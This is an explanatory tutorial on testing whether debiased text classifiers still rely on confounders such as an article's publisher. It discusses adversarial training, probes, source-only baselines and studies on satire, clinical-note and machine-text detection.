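# How to test whether a debiased text classifier still relies on a confounder

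## What it means for a text classifier to rely on a confounder

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories, such as spam or not spam, satire or ordinary news, or clinical notes that do or don't record drug abuse. It learns from correctly labelled examples. When those examples come from several sources, and the sources differ in how often each label occurs, the classifier can score well by recognising a document's source instead of the thing it should detect. Debiasing means using training or post-processing steps to try to prevent this. It is surprisingly hard to tell whether these steps have worked.

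Researchers who build satire detectors usually label articles by publisher, because labeling hundreds of thousands of them by hand is too much work. Everything in *The Onion* counts as satire, and everything in *The New York Times* counts as regular news. A model trained on these labels may learn to recognize *The Onion*'s house style, or just its name. In *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019) tried to measure and remove this effect.

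McHardy and colleagues collected almost 330,000 German articles from 2000 to 2018, 320,219 of them from four regular news sites and 9,643 from eleven satirical ones. All articles from the same publication have the same label. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* supplies more than half of the corpus and *Der Postillon* more than half of the satire, while the satirical magazine *Titanic* contributes 149 articles. A publication's name is typically among its most frequent words, and they left the names in to keep the data realistic.

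A confounder is an attribute of a document, such as the publisher in this corpus, that affects the document's wording, correlates with the label in the training data, and should not decide the prediction. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, take the term from causal inference, where a study of exercise and health must account for age, which affects both. A document's source (its outlet, institution or dataset) is a common confounder in news and in other fields. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, pooled clinical notes from two collections. Drug abuse was documented in 41.1% of the notes in one collection and 19.8% in the other. They think the gap probably reflects how each site sampled its notes, but a classifier can still use it to predict the label.

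### How adversarial training works

In a neural text classifier, an encoder turns a text into a vector, called the representation, and a head turns that vector into a label. In the satire model, the encoder is a recurrent network that processes up to 500 words of an article, followed by an attention layer that gives some words more weight than others. The head is a single layer that outputs the probability of satire. McHardy and colleagues add a second classifier on the same representation, called the adversary, which predicts which of the fifteen publications an article came from, and they train the encoder to make those predictions fail.

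The recipe comes from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, who had a different problem in mind: a classifier learns from labelled film reviews, say, and must then cope with unlabelled book reviews. They start from a theorem that bounds the error in the new domain by the error in the old one plus a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart (plus terms for sample size and for how well any one classifier could do on both). A representation that hides the domain makes the second term small. Put "publication" where they have "domain" and the objective for satire is

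$$E(\theta_f, \theta_y, \theta_d) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda \, L_{\text{conf}}(\theta_f, \theta_d)$$

Here $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ are the parameters of the encoder, the head and the adversary. $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the error in the label predictions, $L_{\text{conf}}$ measures the error in the adversary's predictions of the confounder, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_{\text{conf}}$ relative to $L_{\text{task}}$. The goal of training is a saddle point, where the encoder and head minimize $E$ and the adversary maximizes it. Because $L_{\text{conf}}$ has a minus sign in $E$, the adversary raises $E$ by predicting the confounder well, and the encoder can lower $E$ by making the confounder hard to predict.

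Standard training software moves all parameters downhill on a single loss, which doesn't fit a contest between two parties. The gradient reversal layer, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced, gets round this. It sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no trainable parameters of its own. One training step goes like this:

1. The encoder turns a batch of documents into representations.
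2. The head predicts a label from each one. The reversal layer passes the same representations on to the adversary unchanged, and the adversary predicts their sources.
3. The software computes both losses and sends their gradients (the direction in which each parameter would raise the loss) backwards through the network. The head and the adversary each receive the ordinary gradient of their own loss, so each improves at its own task.
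4. The adversary's gradient travels on towards the encoder, and the reversal layer multiplies it by $-\lambda$ on the way.
5. The encoder receives the sum, $\partial L_{\text{task}}/\partial\theta_f - \lambda\,\partial L_{\text{conf}}/\partial\theta_f$, and steps against it. That step favours representations that help the head and hurt the adversary.

Without the sign flip in step 4, the encoder would learn to make the sources easier to tell apart instead of harder. Even with the flip, the encoder trains against only one adversary, so a different or better-trained classifier might still identify the source when that adversary can't.

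### What the satire experiment found

McHardy and colleagues report precision (the share of articles flagged as satire that are satire), recall (the share of satire that the model flags) and F1, which combines the two. For publications they average the same scores over all fifteen, weighted by size, so the recall figure there is simply the percentage of articles attributed to the right publication. These are the results on the test set:

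| Score | Always guess the commonest class | No adversary | Adversary, λ = 0.2 | Adversary, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satire precision | 0.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 85.0 |
| Satire recall | 0.0 | 50.1 | 49.4 | 42.5 |
| Satire F1 | 0.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 56.6 |
| Publication precision | 29.1 | 44.2 | 30.8 | 31.3 |
| Publication recall | 53.9 | 55.7 | 54.8 | 0.0 |
| Publication F1 | 37.8 | 49.3 | 39.5 | 0.0 |

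The adversary appears to succeed at λ = 0.2, where it lowers satire F1 by half a point and publication F1 almost to the level of a constant guess. McHardy and colleagues conclude that a model can still learn to identify satire when training penalises it for identifying publishers.

The publication scores don't all measure the same thing, though. For the model without an adversary, McHardy and colleagues trained the satire detector, froze its encoder, and then trained a new publication classifier on top. They describe no such step for the adversarial models, whose scores appear to be the adversary's own output. At λ = 0.2, the adversary predicts *Süddeutsche Zeitung* for 98.2% of articles. At λ = 0.7, it predicts *Eine Zeitung*, a satirical site with only 416 articles in the corpus, for 98.7% of them. A classifier that ignored the text could do far better by always predicting *Süddeutsche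 Zeitung*, so the zeros in the last column are a sign that training disrupted the adversary, and poor evidence that the representation has lost information about the publisher. Training a new classifier, called a probe, on the frozen adversarial encoder would have made the comparison fair.

Without any adversary, the publication classifier attributes 55.7% of articles correctly, less than two points above the constant guess. This is also surprising, because publishers are easy to recognise from German news text. In *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning*, Stöckl (2018) reached 98.4% on six publisher classes with a linear model, after deleting publisher marks and author names. His corpus was different and his model took the words directly as input, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But either an encoder trained only on satire keeps little information about the publisher,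 or a single layer on top of it is a poor way to detect that information.

Each publication in the corpus has only one label, so a representation with no information about the publisher would have no information about satire either, whatever the value of λ. McHardy and colleagues read the drop in satire scores at λ = 0.7 as a sign that the two tasks share cues and "cannot be entirely untangled", but in this corpus that would be true whatever the cues were. The λ = 0.2 adversary beats the constant guess by 0.9 points, which is roughly what it would gain by predicting *Der Postillon* whenever an article looked satirical.

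The evidence that the adversary makes the model attend to satire is two example sentences with their attention weights, which is weak evidence either way. The first sentence begins with the dateline "Erfurt ( dpo )", where "dpo" is *Der Postillon*'s parody of the German news agency dpa. The model without an adversary focuses on "dpo", while the adversarial model ignores it and focuses on "die Mordserie" ("the series of murders"). In the second sentence, politicians discuss letting refugees bring their families only if the mothers-in-law come along. The model without an adversary spreads its attention evenly, while the adversarial model focuses on the joke. The second example is encouraging, but the first is harder to interpret because "dpo" is both satire and a mark of the publisher, and "series of murders" could appear in any crime report.

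McHardy and colleagues also did not test on unseen publications. They split the articles at random, 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing, so the test articles came from the same pool of publishers as the training articles. Poor performance on new publishers was one of their two reasons for worrying about the confounder in the first place, and in the slides for their conference talk McHardy and colleagues put it with a question mark. (Stöckl did hold two publishers out, and his satire F1 fell from 96.9% to 76.3%.)

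### Other ways to debias

Adversarial training is one of several families of debiasing methods. Reweighting, as in *Balancing out Bias* (2021), gives each training document a weight inversely proportional to how common its combination of label and confounder is, or discards documents until all combinations are equally common. When a publisher's documents all have the same label, some combinations are empty, and reweighting cannot fill them. Adjustment, the method of Landeiro and Culotta, trains the classifier on the text together with the confounder and averages over the confounder's possible values at prediction time: $p(y|x) = \sum_z p(y|x,z)\,p(z)$. Erasure edits the representation, and *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest edit that removes every linear trace of the confounder. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear classifiers may still recover what linear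 erasure leaves behind, which Saillenfest and Lemberger's *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) aims to remove.

Some methods fit none of these families. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, find the weights that change most when a model learns to predict the speaker's gender and set them to zero in the dementia classifier. Ozturk, Cekinel and Karagoz (2024), in *Make Satire Boring Again*, change the data instead. In their Turkish corpus, all the articles with a given label come from a single publication, and they had ChatGPT rewrite 200 of the satirical articles in plainer prose.

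### Encoded, used, harmful

Saying that a classifier "still relies on" a confounder can mean that the representation encodes the confounder, that the classification head uses it, or that using it causes errors when conditions change. Each claim needs different evidence, but papers on debiasing often switch between them without saying so.

None of the three follows from a correlation in the training data. *UNMASK* (2026) gives the example of MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. A model trained on MNLI may or may not use "never" to make its predictions. When *UNMASK* removed such patterns from the text while keeping the meaning, the predictions of the language model BERT shifted, but those of RoBERTa, a closely related model, did not shift for the contradiction patterns that BERT exploited. Counting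 how labels and sources overlap shows that a shortcut was available. Whether a model uses the shortcut seems to depend partly on how easy it is to learn, as *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) argues.

The confounder is encoded if some classifier can predict it from the representation better than a suitable baseline. A probe tests this, so the publication scores in the satire experiment are evidence only about whether the confounder is encoded. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the task doesn't need.

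A classifier relies on a confounder if its prediction would change when the confounder's trace in the text changed and everything relevant to the label stayed the same. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) shows how much relying on information can differ from encoding it. Sharma and colleagues trained small transformers to close nested brackets correctly. A probe could read the nesting depth from the models' internal vectors (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth on the harder versions of the task), yet deleting the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to the bracket it had to match, cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. These are two-layer models on a toy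 language, and Sharma and colleagues add that the attention mechanism probably does use the depth directions somewhere, so even the conclusion that depth is not used calls for caution. Attention weights can suggest that a text classifier relies on a confounder, but establishing it requires an intervention, such as changing an article's house style while keeping the satire and checking whether the prediction changes.

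Whether relying on a confounder harms a classifier's predictions depends on the data it is used on as well as the model. Landeiro and Culotta imagine a classifier that predicts from tweets whether someone smokes, trained on data in which 90% of the women and 50% of the men are smokers. It will learn to treat words typical of women as signs of smoking. Those words help it predict correctly as long as new users show the same pattern, but they produce false positives if only 10% of the new female users smoke. They call such a change in how often each label occurs for each value of the confounder (here, gender) a confounding shift.

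Whether adjusting for a confounder helps also depends on the direction of the shift. Ding and colleagues trained classifiers on notes in which positive cases were more common at one hospital, then varied the balance at test time. When the balance shifted towards the other hospital, the adjusted classifier did better than the plain one. With sentence embeddings as input, its lead at the most extreme shift was 0.04 to 0.06 on a precision-recall score that runs from 0 to 1. When positive cases became even more concentrated at the first hospital, the plain classifier scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher. Tests that change the correlation between source and label, or hold whole sources out of training, directly measure how much such shifts harm performance. Error rates broken down by source and label can show where the harm occurs, although a high error rate at one source may only mean that its documents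 are harder to classify.

If using the confounder causes errors, then the head uses it, and if the head uses it, then the representation encodes it. So if a good probe doesn't find the confounder in the representation, that is strong evidence against all three claims. Finding it doesn't establish whether the head uses it or whether using it causes errors. A classifier that performs well under one distribution shift may still use the confounder and fail under another.

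## Why overall accuracy is weak evidence, and what to count first

A change in a classifier's test accuracy after debiasing is hard to interpret because accuracy combines documents in which the confounder points to the right label with documents in which it points to the wrong one. Documents on which the confounder helps are usually the large majority.

### Three classifiers and one test set

Suppose a test set has 1,000 articles from two publishers, A and B. Half are satire and half are ordinary news, but A runs mostly satire and B mostly news. The training data have the same proportions.

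| | Satire | News |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 450 | 50 |
| Source B | 50 | 450 |

Each combination of source and label is a cell. Satire from A and news from B are the aligned cells because they follow the training correlation, and together they hold 900 articles. The conflicting cells, news from A and satire from B, go against that correlation and hold only 100 articles in total.

Suppose there are three classifiers. S uses only the source, so it labels every article from A as satire and every article from B as news. C uses only the content and correctly labels 90% of the articles in every cell. M uses both and correctly labels 98% of the articles in each aligned cell and 40% in each conflicting cell.

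| Classifier | Correct in aligned cells (of 900) | Correct in conflicting cells (of 100) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (source only) | 900 | 0 | 90.0% |
| C (content only) | 810 | 90 | 90.0% |
| M (mixed) | 882 | 40 | 92.2% |

M has the highest accuracy of the three, and S and C are tied. But S can't recognise satire at all, and M misclassifies most of B's satire. C is the best choice for finding satire at a new publisher.

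Suppose debiasing turns M into C. The classifier gets 50 more articles right in the conflicting cells and 72 fewer in the aligned ones, so accuracy falls by 2.2 points. If debiasing turns S into C, the gain and the loss are both 90 articles, so accuracy doesn't change. The aligned cells hold nine times as many articles, so losing one percentage point there cancels a gain of nine points in the conflicting cells. A classifier with accuracy $a$ in the aligned cells and $c$ in the conflicting ones has an overall accuracy of $0.9a + 0.1c$. Many pairs of $a$ and $c$ give 90%, such as 95% and 45%, or 92% and 72%.

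Unchanged accuracy is therefore no evidence that debiasing worked or failed. Accuracy would stay at 90% if a method turned S into C, which would remove all reliance on the source, or if it left S as it was, which would remove none. The half-point drop in satire F1 that McHardy and colleagues found with their weaker adversary is also consistent with either outcome.

A fall is just as ambiguous. M loses 2.2 points when it becomes C, which is what success looks like here. But suppose the adversary had instead damaged the features that M uses to recognise satire, leaving it with 97% in the aligned cells and 27% in the conflicting ones. That classifier also scores 90.0%, and it leans on the source more than M did. (With 1,000 test articles, the 95% margin of error around an accuracy of 90% is about 1.9 points either way, so a fall of this size may be hard to tell from chance anyway.)

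A rise in overall accuracy may have nothing to do with the confounder. Many debiasing methods also act as regularisers, which stop a model from fitting its training data too closely and can improve its predictions generally. If regularisation lifted M from 98% to 99% in the aligned cells and left the conflicting cells at 40%, overall accuracy would rise to 93.1%, but the classifier would be wrong about B's satire as often as before.

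*Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) studied methods for reducing bias in models that answer questions about images. The methods were meant to make the models use the right part of the image. They improved accuracy, but through a regularising effect rather than better use of the image. A simple regulariser did about as well without the extra annotations those methods need.

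*Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* (2023) found that deleting random words from the training texts improved text classification partly through regularisation and partly by removing seed words. The texts were labelled automatically using these seed words, so a classifier could learn them instead of the topic. In one control experiment, deleting random words but always keeping the seed words led to significantly worse performance than ordinary random deletion. In another, deleting all the seed words before deleting random words was only slightly better than ordinary random deletion.

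A similar control would work when the confounder is a document's source. Rerunning the debiasing method with the source labels shuffled among the documents prevents it from learning anything about the real sources, so whatever part of the accuracy gain remains did not come from removing the confounder.

### Why a random split repeats the training correlation

Researchers usually make a test set by setting aside a random share of their documents. Because this selection doesn't depend on source or label, each cell makes up about the same share of the test set as of the training set. If the invented corpus had 10,000 articles, with 500 in each conflicting cell, a random tenth would contain between 37 and 63 articles from a given conflicting cell about 19 times out of 20.

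A larger test set doesn't help, because it reproduces the correlation between source and label more precisely. Cross-validation reproduces it in every round. Random splits are good at catching a model that has memorised individual documents, but a source's documents share a house style, which carries over to the test set along with the label it predicts.

The same problem arises before the final test, because anyone who chooses the adversary's strength by the classifier's accuracy on a randomly drawn development set will prefer M to C.

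*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives an example from the detection of malicious prompts, texts that try to make a language model ignore its instructions or produce something harmful. Fomin pooled 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets and trained simple classifiers on language models' internal activations as they read the texts. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half, measured performance. For one of the models, it was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on a separate test set from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn. The first two scores agree so well because both tests used datasets that were also in the training data.

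### What the futility theorem proves

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect good debiasing to raise accuracy on such a test set. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about any method that removes a sensitive attribute $A$ from a representation. In their field, medical imaging, $A$ might be a patient's sex or age. Here it corresponds to the source.

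They divide the input into $X_Z$, the features caused by the condition the classifier should detect, and $X_A$, the features caused by the attribute. They call data unbiased if $X_A$ doesn't help predict the label $Y$ once $X_Z$ is known. They then define two possible goals for a debiased representation $R$ using mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

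- $R$ is effective if ordinary training would have encoded information about the attribute and $R$ encodes none: $I_{\text{train}}(A; R_{\text{ordinary}}) > I_{\text{train}}(A; R) = 0$.
- $R$ is harmless if, on the test data, it carries as much information about the label as the whole input does: $I_{\text{test}}(Y; R) = I_{\text{test}}(Y; X_Z, X_A)$.

The proof is short:

1. Assume that ordinary training keeps the features that help to predict the label and ignores the rest. If it encoded the attribute, then $X_A$ must have helped to predict the training labels. So a representation can be effective only if the training data are biased.
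2. A representation with no information about the attribute can depend only on $X_Z$, so it carries at most $I(Y; X_Z)$ about the label. The whole input carries $I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A \mid X_Z)$. The two can be equal only if the last term is zero, so a representation can be harmless only if the test data are unbiased.
3. If the training and test data have the same distribution, they can't be biased and unbiased at once. No representation can then be both effective and harmless.

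Suppose that, in the invented corpus, C gives each article a satire score, the scores of satire and news follow two bell curves of equal width, and C's threshold is halfway between them. A classifier that also used the source could be more accurate by lowering the threshold for A and raising it for B. With the best thresholds, it would be right on 98.4% of aligned articles and 66.4% of conflicting ones, or 95.2% overall. Removing the source would lower its overall accuracy by 5.2 points. Because it uses content exactly as well as C does, all of that loss would come from losing a clue that works on this test set.

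The theorem compares a debiased representation with an ideal one that uses every available clue, but real classifiers fall short of that ideal. M scores 92.2% where 95.2% was possible, so a debiasing method could still raise its accuracy. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption in step 1 can fail when a model is underfitted or has too little training data, and that debiasing might then help as a regulariser. They doubt that this matters much for large models trained to convergence. The theorem also doesn't quantify the information lost, and losing information need not change any predicted labels.

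Their definition of effectiveness is also very strict. C would fail it because it labels 82% of A's articles satire but only 18% of B's, so its output reveals a lot about the source. The conclusion about accuracy still applies to C, because the argument in step 2 requires only that the representation depend on $X_Z$ alone.

Jones and colleagues also compared adversarial training with ordinary training on eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, drawn from five collections of chest X-ray, skin and eye images. On randomly split data, adversarial training was never clearly better for either patient group and was sometimes worse. They treated this data as unbiased, so there should have been no reliance to remove, and the drops in performance look more like damage to the task than successful debiasing. The drops were largest where the attribute was hardest to predict from the image. They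 suggest that the features of the attribute and the disease may be more tightly entangled in those datasets.

### What to count before testing a model

Some simple counts show how much a classifier could gain by relying on the source, and whether the test data could reveal that reliance. They don't require the debiased model.

The first step is to make a table of label counts by source, separately for the training and test data. The source column may need cleaning before the counts are meaningful. If one source appears under two names, a split meant to hold it out of training may leave part of it in. *Yesterday's News* (2024), a misinformation-detection benchmark built from a collection of 7.2 million news articles, used web domains to map the articles to a consistent list of publishers and dropped news aggregators and social media sites. Fomin merged two datasets that had different names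 but used identical system prompts.

The same kind of table is worth making for other attributes, such as genre, date or format. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) tested detectors of machine-written Russian text and marked some of the human documents as formal in register, to see whether detectors wrongly flagged them more often. The formal documents were exactly the 167 scientific texts in the corpus. The detector flagged them more often, but the data can't show whether register or genre was responsible.

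The next thing to count is single-label sources, whose documents all have the same label. Of the 17 datasets Fomin had after the merger, six contain only malicious texts and five only harmless ones. In one of the other six, 95.3% of the texts are malicious. Anything that identifies a single-label source also reveals the label, so a classifier that recognises the layout of emails from the Enron collection can label them harmless from that alone.

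When researchers label articles by publisher, as in the satire corpus and in *Yesterday's News*, every source has only one label, so the conflicting cells are empty. Sometimes they are empty only because of this labelling method. For example, a satirical site's subscription notices aren't satire, so labelling a few hundred of its pages by hand might turn up some documents for the missing cell.

The source-only baseline puts a number on what the table shows. For each source, find the commonest label in the training data, predict that label for all of the source's test documents, and compute the accuracy:

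$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{source only}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s n_{s,\hat{y}(s)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test documents, $\hat{y}(s)$ is the most common training label for source $s$, and $n_{s,\hat{y}(s)}$ is the number of test documents from $s$ with that label. In the invented corpus, the baseline is classifier S, which scores (450 + 450) / 1,000 = 90%. Always guessing one label would score 50%, so knowing the source adds 40 percentage points. In the satire corpus of McHardy and colleagues, the source-only baseline scores 100%. Always guessing "news" scores 97.1%, which is another reason to distrust accuracy when one label is rare.

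Accuracy can also make the baseline look weaker than it is. In the clinical notes that Ding and colleagues pooled, drug abuse was about twice as common in one collection as in the other, but it appeared in fewer than half of the notes in both. The source-only baseline therefore predicts "no drug abuse" for every note, and its accuracy doesn't reflect the difference between the collections. AUROC does reflect it. If the two collections were the same size, ranking notes by collection alone would give an AUROC of about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking, so it makes sense to report both measures.

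The classifier doesn't usually see the source column, though, so it can exploit the source only if the source can be predicted from the text. You can test this by training a separate classifier to make that prediction. Fomin did this with the language model's activations and identified the dataset correctly 89% of the time, or 96.6% after converting the activations into a larger set of sparse features. Deleting obvious clues to the source may not be enough, since Stöckl's model could still identify publishers after he had removed their names.

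Some of this success may come from the label. In the invented corpus, someone who knew only whether an article was satire could guess its source correctly 90% of the time. Repeating the test separately on satire and news shows whether the text contains other traces of the source.

Some of those traces come from the way people collected and processed the documents. Kirichenko found 17 human documents, and no machine documents, in which more than a tenth of the sentences were verbatim repeats. Faulty text extraction caused the repetition in most of them. One feature, which measured similarity between paragraphs, had missing values for every text from two Russian news sites but for none of the machine texts, so a classifier could learn to treat a missing value as a sign of human writing.

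Debiasing may also be more worth trying when the source is easy to predict. When Jones and colleagues trained on deliberately biased images and tested on unbiased ones, adversarial training tended to help the disadvantaged group if the attribute was easy to predict from the image, but made results substantially worse for both groups if it was hard to predict. It is an open question whether the same holds for text.

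### A perfect ranking and a useless threshold

The source-only baseline needs a rule for sources that are missing from the training data, and the result can depend heavily on that rule. In the Russian study, Kirichenko assembled 1,882 documents. Four generation channels, each with its own language model, produced 1,079 of them. The other 803 were human texts published before 2022, from 124 sources, and no source supplied both human and generated texts.

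Kirichenko trained classifiers on several sets of inputs and evaluated each on eighteen holdouts. Each holdout was a group of documents kept out of training, such as those from one topic, genre, model or set of sources. Five holdouts contained only human texts, so AUROC is undefined for them. The table gives the median AUROC over the other thirteen, and the median false positive rate, which is the share of human texts that a classifier labelled machine-written.

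| Input to the classifier | Median AUROC | Median false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 22 style features | 0.9973 | 0.0380 |
| Four formatting features | 0.9775 | 0.0118 |
| Genre only | 0.6667 | 1.0000 |
| Text length only | 0.4364 | 0.6276 |

In the first row, the source-only classifier ranks the documents perfectly but labels every human text as machine-written. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the false positive rate depends on where the human texts' scores fall relative to a threshold, here 0.5. Suppose the classifier gives every text from a familiar machine channel a score of 0.98 and every text from an unfamiliar human source a score of 0.6. All the machine texts rank above all the human ones, so AUROC is 1, but the human texts also score above 0.5, so the false positive rate is 1 as well.

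Something like this probably happened in the study. A model whose only input is the name of the source has to give every document from an unseen source the same default score. That score need not be on the human side of 0.5, especially since machine texts were the majority in this corpus. In many of the holdouts, the machine texts came from channels that the model had seen in training, and those scored higher still. The explanation also fits the source-only model's lowest AUROC on any holdout, which was exactly 0.5. A model gets that AUROC if it gives every test document the same score, as this one would if the machine channel were also new to it.

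The model with the perfect AUROC used none of the text, yet it ranked the documents slightly better than the style classifier, which scored 0.9973. The style classifier's high score therefore can't establish that it recognises machine writing. The false positive rates do separate the two models. The style classifier wrongly flagged 3.8% of human texts at the median, so its features, unlike a source's name, carry over to new human sources. But those features might still reflect something that all the human sources share, such as having been scraped from web pages. The four formatting features alone did nearly as well, and formatting could be a sign of machine writing or of how each half of the corpus was collected.

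Kirichenko concludes that the results don't transfer to a platform where people and machines both post, which is where a detector would be used. Testing a detector for that setting would require sources that each contain both human and machine text. A label-by-source table would have shown that these sources were missing before anyone trained a model.

### What accuracy is still good for

Measuring accuracy is still necessary. A classifier that gives the same answer for every document doesn't rely on the source, and no probe could recover the source from its output, so it would pass almost any test for reliance. Accuracy is the quickest way to find out that such a classifier is useless, since it would score 50% on the invented corpus. When a strong adversary cut the satire F1 of McHardy and colleagues' model by about ten points, the drop was a good reason to look for damage, though it couldn't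 identify the cause on its own.

Accuracy can also rule out complete reliance on the source. No classifier that uses only the source can score above 90% on the invented test set, so M's 92.2% shows that it uses at least some of the content. But failing to beat the source-only baseline doesn't show that a classifier ignores content, because C uses only content and doesn't beat it either.

Very high overall accuracy can be stronger evidence. If a classifier makes $e$ errors on a test set with $n$ conflicting documents, its accuracy on those documents is at least $1 - e/n$, even if all the errors are on them. M makes 78 errors, so this lower bound is only 22% on the 100 conflicting articles (its actual accuracy on them is 40%). A classifier with 99% overall accuracy would make 10 errors, so it would classify at least 90 of the 100 correctly. The bound is high only when conflicting documents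 far outnumber errors. If every source in a corpus has only one label, there are no conflicting documents, and a classifier could reach 100% accuracy by recognising the publisher.

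## Training a probe to recover the confounder after debiasing

The most direct way to find out whether a representation still encodes a confounder is to train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the confounder from it. McHardy and colleagues did not train a probe to predict the publisher from their adversarial encoders' representations. A probe's score can differ a lot from the adversary's, and Elazar and Goldberg (2018) measured this difference on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*.

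### An adversary at 50% and an attacker at 63%

Elazar and Goldberg trained each classifier either to tell happy tweets from sad ones or to tell whether a tweet mentioned another user. For the first task, they sorted the tweets by emoji and then deleted the emojis. For the second, they deleted the mentions. The attributes to hide were the tweet author's race, gender and age.

The race labels came from DIAL, a corpus of 59.2 million tweets whose compilers estimated race from each author's location and wording. The labels therefore reflect dialect (African-American or Standard American English) and are unusually easy to predict from the text. The gender and age labels came from PAN16, a set of 436 Twitter users labelled by hand, with up to 1,000 tweets each.

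Elazar and Goldberg took at least 160,000 tweets from each corpus for training and 10,000 for development. They balanced the data so that each attribute value was equally common within each task label. Guessing the attribute from the task label alone is therefore right half the time.

They used gradient reversal to train a recurrent encoder against an adversary with one hidden layer. Then they froze the encoder and trained a new network, the "attacker", with the same architecture as the adversary and on the same tweets. On the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race correctly 49.0% of the time and the attacker 56.0%. For the other three task-attribute pairs, the attacker's accuracy was between 57.3% and 63.1%, while the differences they report imply that the adversary's was within four points of 50%.

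| Task and attribute | Classifier trained on the text itself | Attacker, undebiased encoder | Attacker, debiased encoder | Task accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4, 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2, 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5, 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7, 72.5 |

With 10,000 tweets, the 95% margin of error is about one point, so even 56.0% is clearly above chance. The adversary removed some information, but much of the drop from the first column of figures to the third happened without it, because an author's dialect is of little use to an encoder trained on sentiment. For gender, the adversary removed only 1.6 of the 10.1 points by which the probe's accuracy exceeded chance without debiasing.

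These figures probably understate the leakage, because the attacker used the same tweets as the adversarial training. When Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race test on 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Some leakage remained even within the training tweets, where attackers trained on 90% of them scored between 58.1% and 64.3% on the other 10%.

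Rare words may explain part of this. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race experiment with ten random seeds, then compared the tweets on which nearly all the attackers agreed and those on which they split evenly. Words that occurred only in the first group were rarer in the training data. A rare word appears too seldom in training for the encoder to unlearn the word's association with the confounder. In a news corpus, the names of minor columnists could have the same effect.

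They then tried to strengthen the adversary in thirteen ways: five larger hidden layers, five other values of λ, and ensembles of two, three or five adversaries. On race, with the sentiment task, only the ensemble of five reduced the attacker's accuracy, to 54.8%. Eleven of the variations increased it, and λ = 5 stopped the classifier from learning sentiment at all. Most variations reduced the attacker's accuracy on gender and age, but the lowest it reached was 54.1% for gender and 53.2% for age, and the variation that
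 produced the age result also lowered task accuracy by 5.7 points. With 5,000 or 8,000 hidden units in the adversary, age was slightly easier to recover than with no adversary.

### Why an adversary at chance is weak evidence

At λ = 3, the adversary for race scored within about 0.1 points of 50%, closer than at any other setting. But the attacker scored 60.2% at that setting, its highest on that task, so choosing λ by the adversary's score would have selected the encoder that leaked the most information about race.

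The attacker had no more capacity than the adversary, but it was trained on a fixed encoder. Suppose an encoder outputs a single number, +1 for source A and −1 for source B. The adversary learns that positive means A, and the encoder responds by swapping the signs. The adversary is now wrong about every document, so it relearns the rule, and the encoder swaps the signs again. Averaged over training, the adversary is right about half the time, even though the number always identifies the source perfectly. A probe trained after the encoder is frozen would score 100%.

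An adversary that scores well below chance is also a sign of leakage. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) included a loss that penalised the encoder whenever the adversary gave a high probability to the correct attribute value. When the attribute had only two values, the encoder learned to make the adversary predict the wrong one. A probe could still recover the attribute, so they used that loss only for an attribute with three values.

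An adversary that can still recover the confounder at the end of training is much better evidence, because the encoder was trained to prevent this.

### How to run the probe

1. Freeze the encoder, discard the adversary, and save the vector that the head receives for each document.
2. Take documents that the encoder did not see in training and divide them into training, validation and test sets for the probe. Balance the sources within each label, for reasons given below.
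3. Train several kinds of probe: a linear one, a multilayer network, a kernel method such as a support vector machine (SVM), and a tree-based or nearest-neighbour method. Tune each of them on the validation set.
4. Repeat with several random seeds for the probes and, if the budget allows, for the debiasing itself.
5. Pick the strongest probe on the validation set and report its accuracy on the test set, with a confidence interval.
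6. Do the same with the undebiased encoder, and train a classifier to predict the source from the raw text.

The choice of vector in step 1 can change the result considerably. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues put an extra network, the scrubber, between the encoder and the head. On DIAL, a probe for race had an F1 of 69.7 on the encoder's output and 58.2 on the scrubber's, where chance is 50. The head receives the scrubber's output, so the lower score applies to the classifier, but the higher score applies if someone reuses the encoder for another purpose.

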